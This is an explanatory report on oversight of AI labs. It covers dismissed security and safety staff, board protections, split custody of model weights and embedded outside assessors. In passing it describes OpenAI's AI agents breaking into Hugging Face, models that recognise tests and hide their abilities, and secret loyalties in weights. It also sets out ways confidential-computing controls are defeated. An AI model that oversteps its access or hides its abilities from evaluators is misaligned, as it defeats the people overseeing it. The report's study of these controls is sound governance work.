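Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, in late 2020 after teenagers hijacked the accounts of famous users. The company dismissed him in January 2022. In July he sent a complaint to the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice, and newspapers published it the following month.

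Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees could enter the live systems holding users' data, and that the company kept no adequate record of what they did there. He also accused executives of misleading the board. According to the complaint, they told him to give directors an oral report instead of a detailed written one. A later presentation to the board's risk committee stated that 92 per cent of staff computers had security software, but omitted that the software had found serious problems on about a third of them. Zatko said he was preparing a correction when Parag Agrawal, the new chief executive, dismissed him.

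Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his complaint was full of inaccuracies. Zatko could have been a poor manager and still have been right about the missing records. The case illustrates how a board can have a committee for security risk and still depend on executives to decide what information reaches it. The weak controls that made Zatko worry about foreign agents would also have made it hard to prove misuse by anyone senior.

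A similar dispute arose at Meta. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at its messaging service WhatsApp, claimed in a 2025 lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that the company punished him for raising this with executives. Meta said he had performed poorly. Outsiders can rarely judge a security chief's performance, which makes it a convenient reason to give for a dismissal.

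### OpenAI dismisses three safety employees

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and that the employees had broken the trust their work required.

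Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its own AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

They answered on October 8 with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and give a separate account for each person:

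- Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, which had no precedent. Close communication with outsiders was essential to it.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
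- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

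Korbak said the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). He said the only reason he received, given orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any and called the dismissals "pretextual", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

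OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader endorsed the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors and setting clear rules for working with them.

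In its public replies, OpenAI did not identify the information, the people who received it or the rules the employees had broken. The public also does not know what started the investigation, or whether anyone independent of management reviewed the evidence before the dismissals. METR knows what Korbak told its staff but declined to comment, and what it knows would not resolve the accusations unrelated to METR.

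The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. This is some evidence against the idea that the company wanted to keep METR out, though the dispute had made excluding METR much more awkward. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who don't know which conduct got their colleagues fired may avoid conversations that the rules allow. On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

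### The dismissals of 2024

After OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for alleged leaking, he also defended himself by appealing to the company's norms. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wrote a memo about security after a serious security incident, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board. He said the company later told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

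OpenAI disputed this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. According to the newspaper, a hacker had entered an internal discussion forum in early 2023, and OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public.

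Another possible motive is company politics. The Decoder describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the letter in which most employees demanded that the board resign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and found the stated grounds for dismissal very weak if that account was accurate.

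If OpenAI did punish him for the memo, it treated the board as unauthorised to read a report about its own company's security. In the 2026 case, by contrast, the three employees do not say that they lost their jobs for warning the board, and OpenAI alleges repeated violations, one of which apparently involved an executive's private email. In both cases, an employee says everybody worked this way and the company says there were rules. Both can be true, because organisations often tolerate conduct that their written policies forbid. But when nearly everyone has broken a rule, managers can choose whom to punish for it.

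### Telling protection from retaliation

An abrupt dismissal without written reasons is weak evidence of retaliation. A company that had caught a real leaker would also cut off access immediately and say little, partly to avoid drawing attention to what was leaked. A violation is equally weak evidence that the dismissal was fair if investigating almost any of the employee's colleagues would have uncovered one too.

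How the company treats other people who broke the same rule is more informative. Suppose 30 researchers at a lab have shared documents without formal approval, and five of them have criticised management. If the lab dismisses three people, all of them critics, something other than the rule probably guided the choice. Three people picked at random would all be critics only about once in 400 times. If the lab instead dismisses three of the five critics and 15 of the other 25, both groups lose 60 per cent, and criticism appears to have made no difference. A reviewer would still have to check whether the critics had shared more sensitive material.

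A written rule that predates the conduct also supports the company. If an investigation began soon after a complaint, and no monitoring alert explains why, that supports the employee. Reading the documents would show whether a foreign state or competitor could have used anything in them. An outsider cannot obtain most of this evidence, and a lab has a fair reason not to publish it, but a reviewer could read it in confidence.

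California's AI transparency act gives employees some help in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and show the reports every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The channel does not cover ordinary conversations with an evaluator, so it may be of little use to someone in Korbak's position.

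### Making the team harder to command

Other industries have tried to protect employees who check their superiors. Those protections can be judged by whether they bind the chief executive and whether the leadership can suspend them without anyone else's approval.

**Appointment and removal.** The accounting scandals of the early 2000s led Congress to require every listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires and oversees the outside auditor. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, an internal auditor at the telecommunications company WorldCom, found billions of dollars of false entries. She reported partly to the finance chief, who asked her to postpone her audit. But she also reported to the head of the audit committee, who had the authority to act. She went to the committee head, and the company dismissed the finance chief within weeks.

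A lab's board could give its security chief the same protection by reserving the power to appoint and remove that person. This would stop the chief executive from firing the security chief, but a chief executive who controls the board could reverse it. Since 2020, an FTC order has required Facebook, now Meta, to employ privacy compliance officers whom only a committee of independent directors can remove, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot cancel the order. The order covers users' privacy, not the misuse of AI models, but it shows that a regulator can stop even a controlling chief executive from removing someone in such a job.

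A leader who cannot dismiss an investigator can still underfund the investigator's department. TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to prevent money laundering, and it and its parent company agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Executives had held spending down under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", even as the bank's profits and risks grew. Audit committees are partly protected from this because the law lets them decide how much the company must pay for auditors and advisers. A lab's security team would need a similar guarantee for computing power as well as money, since people can no longer read everything that AI agents do.

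A log that leaders cannot alter would have helped settle several of these disputes, including who read which data at Twitter. The lab could continuously send an encrypted copy to an outside body that cannot read it without a key held by independent directors. A chief executive could not erase the copies already sent or secretly stop new ones. Logs are less useful against spoken orders, and someone independent has to review them.

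A lab could suspend a suspected leaker's access immediately but wait to dismiss the person until an outside lawyer or retired judge has examined the evidence. The delay would add little security risk, since the suspect could take nothing more in the meantime. The reviewer should report to independent directors and be able to see how the company treated comparable cases. Uber's experience suggests that outsiders can uncover what a security team has hidden, though the law firm that investigated Uber had the support of a board that wanted an answer. A reviewer chosen and paid by management would lack both independence and that kind of support.

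Anthropic became subject to the audit committee rules when it listed its shares, but newly listed companies have up to a year before every committee member must be independent. The law requires a confidential channel only for complaints about accounting and auditing, but a board could extend it to complaints about the use of unreleased models without waiting for Congress.

In banking, regulators reinforce these internal protections. In Britain, the head of compliance at a large bank needs regulators' approval, and a non-executive director has to oversee the protection of whistleblowers. Under European Union rules, a bank's management cannot remove its head of risk without the consent of the directors who supervise management. Such arrangements do not always stop a chief executive from misusing a security team, as Staley did at Barclays, but regulators could punish him even though the bank's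 board kept him on.

No regulator has that role for AI labs. Requiring labs to notify officials about a change of security chief would be safer than giving officials a veto, which they could use to put more pressure on the lab. International guidelines for banks already recommend that when a head of compliance leaves, both the board and the supervisor are told, along with the reasons. A similar rule for labs would guarantee that independent directors could question a departing security chief without the chief executive in the room. OpenAI's security chief, Matt Knight, announced his departure in a post on X in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026).

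## Can custody of model weights be split among several parties?

Under threshold custody, the key to a model's encrypted weights is split among *n* people, and at least *t* of them must cooperate to unlock the weights. If fewer than *t* of the key holders work for the lab, its leaders cannot unlock the weights without outside help, even if the chief executive replaces a security chief who refuses an order.

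Two-person approval, which Anthropic and OpenAI already use, gives weaker protection than threshold custody because it is a rule in the lab's own software, and whoever administers the software can change the rule. Under threshold custody, the administrators have no complete key to hand over.

### Sharing the number 13

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret. A lab would use it to split the tiny key that encrypts the weights, not the terabytes of weights themselves.

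Suppose the key is the number 13 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The method uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. The dealer, the person or machine that splits the key, picks two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 5 and 2, and forms the polynomial *f*(*x*) = 13 + 5*x* + 2*x*². Each holder receives the polynomial's value at a different *x*.

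| Holder (*x*) | 13 + 5*x* + 2*x*² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 46 | 12 |
| 4 | 65 | 14 |
| 5 | 88 | 3 |

The secret is *f*(0), a value that no holder received. For any polynomial of this form, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), because the terms in *x* and *x*² cancel. The first three holders therefore calculate 3·3 − 3·14 + 12 = −21, then add 17 twice to get the secret, 13. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

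Holders 1 and 2 together can compute 3·3 − 3·14 = −33, which is 1 modulo 17, so they know that the secret is *f*(3) + 1 modulo 17. But *f*(3) could be any number from 0 to 16 with equal probability, and so could the secret. They know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and extra computing power would not help them. Cutting a long password into five pieces would be much less secure, since each stolen piece would leave a thief less to guess. A real key would be so large that nobody could try every possibility.

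A dealer who sees the whole key can keep a copy or give out inconsistent shares. Since 1985, cryptographers have had methods that let holders check whether their shares are consistent. Holders can also generate a key jointly, so that no dealer ever sees it.

Holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If they add the values of a second random polynomial with no constant term, such as 4*x* + *x*², the first three shares become 8, 9 and 16, and 3·8 − 3·9 + 16 is still 13. A thief who stole one old share and later steals two new ones cannot combine them. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares.

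### Unlocking the weights to use them

Secret sharing protects a key only while nobody is using it. To run a model, chips have to do arithmetic with the unencrypted weights, so the weights must be readable somewhere. If three holders combined their shares to decrypt the weights on an ordinary server, the server's administrator could copy the weights and would no longer need the holders.

Confidential computing offers a partial solution. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model in one. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) In outline, the process has five steps:

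1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores only the encrypted version. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts an enclave and loads a program whose only task is to run the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a new public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only this enclave can read.
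4. The key service checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved programs. If it finds a match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its sealed memory and starts answering questions.

Security then depends on who controls the list of approved programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the administrator's account at the lab's cloud provider and uses "a simple policy edit" to gain permission to decrypt the weights. A chief executive could order the administrator to make the same edit.

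A quorum of holders could prevent this. Each would keep a share of the key on a separate device. The device would check the enclave's signed statement itself, then send the share encrypted so that only that enclave could read it. The enclave would combine the shares, so the complete key would never exist outside it. The shares would also serve as a backup, because an enclave that keeps a key only in memory loses it when the power fails.

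The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, and the start-up Mithril Security have built a small demonstration of the underlying idea. The institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes how a "custodian" lets a "borrower" run a model on the borrower's own machines without direct access to the weights. Under split custody, the lab would be the borrower of its own model.

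The holders' most important decision would be what the approved program allows. If it answers any question from anyone the chief executive chooses, the quorum prevents copying but not misuse, and a group of six could still use the strongest model as they liked. To restrain them, the program would have to send records of its use to someone outside the lab, refuse to run without guardrails, and shut down after a fixed period unless the holders renewed their approval. Chip makers could build a similar limit into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI chips that work only with a valid licence.

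Custody also has to begin early, because weights normally exist in readable form when training ends, and an executive could keep a copy then. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable version as soon as the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside an enclave, so that the lab never has direct access to its own weights. Training in an enclave is safer but would disrupt researchers' constant retraining.

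The hardware is less trustworthy when the person it must restrain owns it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the key-release system among the threats that confidential computing does not stop. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including, in some cases, keys that sign the statements in step 3. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary server pass for an enclave.

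O'Gara and colleagues say that resisting physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, needs further research. For now, an enclave in a lab's own data centre would make misuse harder but not impossible. A chief executive would have to find engineers willing to break into it.

### Could the weights stay split while the model runs?

Secure multiparty computation removes the need to trust an enclave, because the parties compute on their separate shares and nobody ever puts the weights together. Suppose one weight is 5. One party could hold 12 and another 10, since 12 + 10 = 22, which equals 5 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own number by 3. Modulo 17, the first party gets 2 and the second gets 13. These add up to 15, the right answer, and neither party has learned the weight.

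That step takes little work because the 3 is public. When both numbers are secret, the parties have to exchange messages to multiply them, and some other functions in a language model take many exchanges. PUMA, a system that Ye Dong and colleagues described in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days. Researchers have since built faster systems, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

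A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both methods as possible ways to share control of a model and calls for proofs of concept.

If multiparty computation became practical, each party would have to take part in computing every answer and could stop at any time. That would be a much stronger check than approving a program once. But each party would need its own data centre, and enough of them could still secretly pool their shares and rebuild the weights.

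An approach that takes less computation is to divide the weights so that each party holds some layers of the model and nobody can run it alone. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much training someone would need to replace a missing part. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how many weights it contained. They thought splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive.

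Splitting the weights is better suited to partners with few resources than to a frontier lab. In the experiments, the party trying to restore the model had all the training data or a simulator of the model's environment. A lab's leaders would also have the data, plus the chips and the engineers that trained the model the first time.

### Who can command the key holders?

Splitting a key into shares ensures that a minimum number of shares is needed to unlock the weights, but not that the holders are independent. Suppose a lab gives its five shares to the chief executive, the head of research, the head of security and two independent directors, and any three shares can unlock the weights. The chief executive can order the two subordinates to cooperate, and the directors may never find out. If four shares were required, the chief executive would need to win over only one director.

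The controls on American nuclear weapons can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but by design they do not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. Two officers in a Minuteman missile control centre must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew in another centre must do so too. Coded locks, which the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s, keep a weapon unusable until higher command supplies the code. The crews check only that the order is authentic. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training as a launch officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

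People under time pressure may also bypass a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that commanders kept the Minuteman unlocking code at eight zeros for years so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A lab can solve the problem of command by requiring two quorums, one inside the company and one outside. To split the key 13, the dealer picks a random number, say 6, for the insiders and assigns 7 to the outsiders, since 6 + 7 = 13. Shamir's method then divides each number among three people in that group, any two of whom can recover it. All three insiders together can recover only the 6, which reveals nothing about the key.

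Unlocking the weights now requires both the company and two outsiders whom the chief executive cannot command. The rule also makes theft harder, because a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit or rob people in separate organisations.

How many outsiders should have to agree? In the invented example below, each of three outsiders has a one in ten chance of giving in to an improper request. When the lab makes a proper request, each has a one in ten chance of being unreachable or having lost their share. The outcomes for each outsider are independent of those for the others.

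| Outsiders who must agree | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Two of three is a reasonable compromise, provided the outsiders are independent. If two of them always yield to the same pressure, for example because they answer to the same government, the chance that an improper request succeeds rises from 2.8 to 10 per cent.

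Since 2010, insiders and outsiders have shared control of one of the internet's most important cryptographic keys. The key authenticates the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, and helps computers detect forged answers. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, usually uses the key four times a year, at a secure site in Virginia or California. ICANN staff control the building and the safes, but at least three of the seven outside volunteers assigned to each site must also take part. Each volunteer holds a physical key to a deposit box containing a smartcard. ICANN broadcasts each ceremony online and publishes its script.

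In April 2020 the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so some sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff signed nine months of material instead of the usual three to reduce the need for another meeting. The exception was sensible and public, but for one day the insiders physically held everything they needed. A lab's leaders could use a real or invented emergency to ask outsiders for their shares, so the outsiders would need to agree in advance never to hand them over.

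### Choosing the outsiders

Independent directors are the easiest choice of outside holder because they are legally responsible for the company and executives can reach them quickly. But a chief executive who controls the shareholders' votes can replace them, and if their shares of custody pass automatically to their successors, the new holders may be friendlier to the chief executive. To prevent this, a lab could require the other outside holders to approve any transfer of custody.

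Trustees are harder for executives to replace. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has gained some of the knowledge that a key holder would need to judge a request to unlock a model. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and promised the trustees regular briefings. Anthropic also gives them its unredacted safety plans. The trustees currently hold no key, and if they did, they would still depend on the company for most of the facts.

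A government has the experts and guards to protect a share well, but it is also the holder most able to coerce the others, through courts, export controls or threats. If its approval were essential, officials could demand concessions every time a lab wanted to update its model, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that some would. Making the government one of three outside holders, and requiring approval from any two of them, would be safer.

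Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes, as its author's best guess, that nine founding countries each hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and that two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States would therefore need the agreement of five other countries, which is meant to stop it from seizing the project once AGI is built.

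But six of the other eight countries could unlock the weights without the United States, which might not accept this. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the other members could not take back weights already decrypted there. Forethought therefore also proposes putting kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding members could use. The switches would have to work even if a host government that controlled the building tried to block them.

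A rival lab would understand what it was approving better than any other holder would, and it would have a strong motive to refuse if a competitor's chief executive tried to gain unchecked power. But it would have almost as strong a motive to delay the competitor's next product, and regular cooperation between rivals over when to release models could break competition law. A rival might be better suited to a narrower role, such as approving only requests to export weights or run a model without guardrails.

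The cloud companies that rent servers to labs already have a kind of veto. NVIDIA notes that whoever operates the machines can still switch them off or refuse to start a program, even if confidential computing prevents the operator from reading the weights. A lab that moves its models into its own data centres brings that power inside the company. In October, Anthropic (2026) mentioned its own data centre construction when it added new goals for physical security.

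Deadlock is less of a danger if different actions need different approvals. The holders' devices could automatically send their shares to any program the holders had already approved, so a server could restart overnight without anyone having to approve it again. New programs would need both quorums. Stopping a model should take fewer people than unlocking it, though a person who could stop it alone could blackmail the lab or sabotage it for a foreign state.

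Losing too many shares could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptology researchers, had to rerun an election because counting the encrypted votes required keys from all three trustees and one had lost theirs. The society then changed the rule to require only two of the three keys.

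### What are the holders approving?

Independent holders can still all make the same mistake. On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to approve any transfer from the account, and they approved this one by mistake, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou.

The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare transfers, and altered the page that Bybit's signers saw. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the account. The signers' separate hardware devices did not display the transaction in a form they could easily understand, so in effect they all relied on the same altered page to know what they were signing.

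Key holders at a lab would face a harder version of this problem, because they would be approving a complicated program identified only by a fingerprint. A chief executive could call the program a routine update even if it also copied the weights to another server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties read the program's source code and each build the finished program from it separately. If the build process is fully reproducible, every party should get the same fingerprint, so a difference means that somebody has added something.

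An outside holder would therefore need its own engineers, computers that the lab did not supply, and enough time to use them, none of which a retired judge with a smartcard would have. The source code might also reveal some of the lab's methods, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the program can be generic, only loading and running whatever model it receives, so it should contain no secrets and need few changes. Even a perfect check of the program would not detect a secret loyalty in the weights. Detecting that would require testing the model.

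### What labs have adopted

No frontier lab is publicly known to have given anyone outside the company a share of the key to its weights. The closest existing practice is to require a colleague's approval. Anthropic said in May 2025 that an employee who needs access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

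In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic specified that the second person is another employee. The company still excluded sophisticated insiders, as its 2025 policy had, and added that defending against them would require more than it had achieved. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights but does not identify the parties. OpenAI encrypts those weights in storage and in transit, but the framework does not mention encrypting them while a model is running.

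Anthropic has considered going further. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February its candidates for ambitious security research included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development and a trial in which even researchers would work with models only through an interface. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects: a small-scale imitation of an extremely secure research environment and a way to prove which weights produced a given answer.

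By October Anthropic had a prototype of the second running on the systems that serve its models. Outside key holders could use such a tool to check that a lab was running the model they had approved and not an altered copy. Anthropic developed it to detect tampering by sophisticated attackers, and has not said that anyone outside the company will receive the results.

Split custody would be easiest to introduce for models that a lab has stopped using. If a lab shelved a model it considered too dangerous to release, it could encrypt the weights, divide the key between insiders and outsiders, and store the shares in safes. It would need no enclave until someone wanted to run the model again, and the holders would have weeks to consider the request. The lab would also have to destroy every other copy, and the outsiders could not confirm with certainty that it had.

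## Can outside overseers work inside a highly secured lab?

Outside key holders can refuse to unlock a model, but they cannot tell what a lab's leaders are doing with the copies already in use, so someone independent has to go inside and check. Each overseer is another possible leak, and one with access to every compartment would be more useful to a spy than almost any employee. The lab can reduce this risk by choosing what overseers see, but that also allows it to mislead them.

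The risk an overseer adds depends on how many people already have access. If 2,000 employees can read a set of documents, six overseers increase the number of possible leakers by 0.3 per cent. If the lab has restricted access to 20 people, the same six increase it by 30 per cent. The security objection to outsiders is therefore strongest where the fewest insiders are left to notice misconduct.

METR, the non-profit evaluator that has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, has reported two security incidents of its own (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time.

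METR protects labs' secrets much as labs do. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal code name such as "playful-panda". These precautions are sensible, but they give METR the same problem the labs have. If the few researchers on a project misjudge a model or become too friendly with the lab, hardly any of their colleagues know enough to correct them.

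A government might also obtain a lab's secrets from an overseer by legal means. On September 30, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an investigation covering leading labs and METR. The agency expected to demand information from the companies within weeks. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) then reported subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 15. These reports establish that the FTC was investigating METR, but not that it demanded METR's documents. The law restricts what the FTC can publish from material it obtains this way, but the agency can share some of it with Congress and other agencies. A lab that fears losing secrets through an overseer therefore has a reason to keep the overseer's notes in its own building.

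### Four forms of access

Labs have most often given outsiders access by letting them send questions to a model and read the answers. OpenAI has done this with early versions of its models since GPT-4, letting outside teams use their own methods. The lab needs to tell the testers very little about how it trained the model. But the testers can't be sure that they have the lab's strongest model, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

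Evaluators with access to a model's weights and internal workings can retrain it to check whether it was holding back, or look for signs of a hidden goal. In a controlled environment, the weights stay on the lab's machines and the evaluators leave with only their results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that weights may be necessary to reproduce a test. She also warned that evaluators who test only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weak model outperform a stronger one.

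Documents and interviews can show what a lab uses its models for. To review an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined this approach with testing. Each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

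An *embedded assessor* works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these assessors can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff. They can also investigate things nobody planned to show them.

The forms differ most in whether they would help with the chief executive who limits the strongest model to a group of six.

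| Form of access | Could it reveal that the six are misusing the model? | What could the overseer leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | No, because answers to test questions do not show how other people use the model | What the model can do |
| Weights and internals in a controlled environment | It might reveal a secret loyalty, but not what the six are doing | Details of the model's design, and the weights themselves if the controls fail |
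| Documents and interviews | Only if the documents include records of use, or an employee talks | Plans, methods and results |
| Embedding | Possibly, if the assessor can read the records of use without asking the six | Almost anything an employee in the same position could leak |

### The arrangements of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees lasting access to its offices and internal tools. OpenAI published principles for outside assessment in September and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

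| | METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI's four assessors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | METR lives on donations | METR lives on donations, while Goodfire is a business | METR lives on donations, and Anthropic has supplied free use of its models |
| What they can see | Evidence of what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
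| Who can redact or delay | METR had to allow for redactions of intellectual property | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Anthropic can redact certain categories of information but cannot veto findings |
| Who can end it | OpenAI, which controlled access to its site | OpenAI, by withdrawing from the agreements | Anthropic |

METR is less dependent on the labs' money than a paid auditor would be. It says it is funded by donations, and its *Updates* mention about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. The labs do give it access and free tokens. Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, took investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic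 in 2025.

Anthropic's terms give METR a good deal of freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants assessors to understand its systems about as well as it does, and that assessors should not hold its shares. But Anthropic decides whether a finding falls into a category it may redact, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could therefore redact a great deal if a category is broad, or if it interprets a narrow one generously.

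METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how the terms work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

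Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this because METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's explanation, that the missing information could speed up other AI developers, is believable, but only METR and Anthropic can judge it. When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter dated December 4. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

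Access to unredacted material still made a difference. In a public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had not lied, since it also considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. But an overseer limited to the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two. Anthropic also allowed the criticism to appear, which is some evidence that it was not using redactions to avoid embarrassment.

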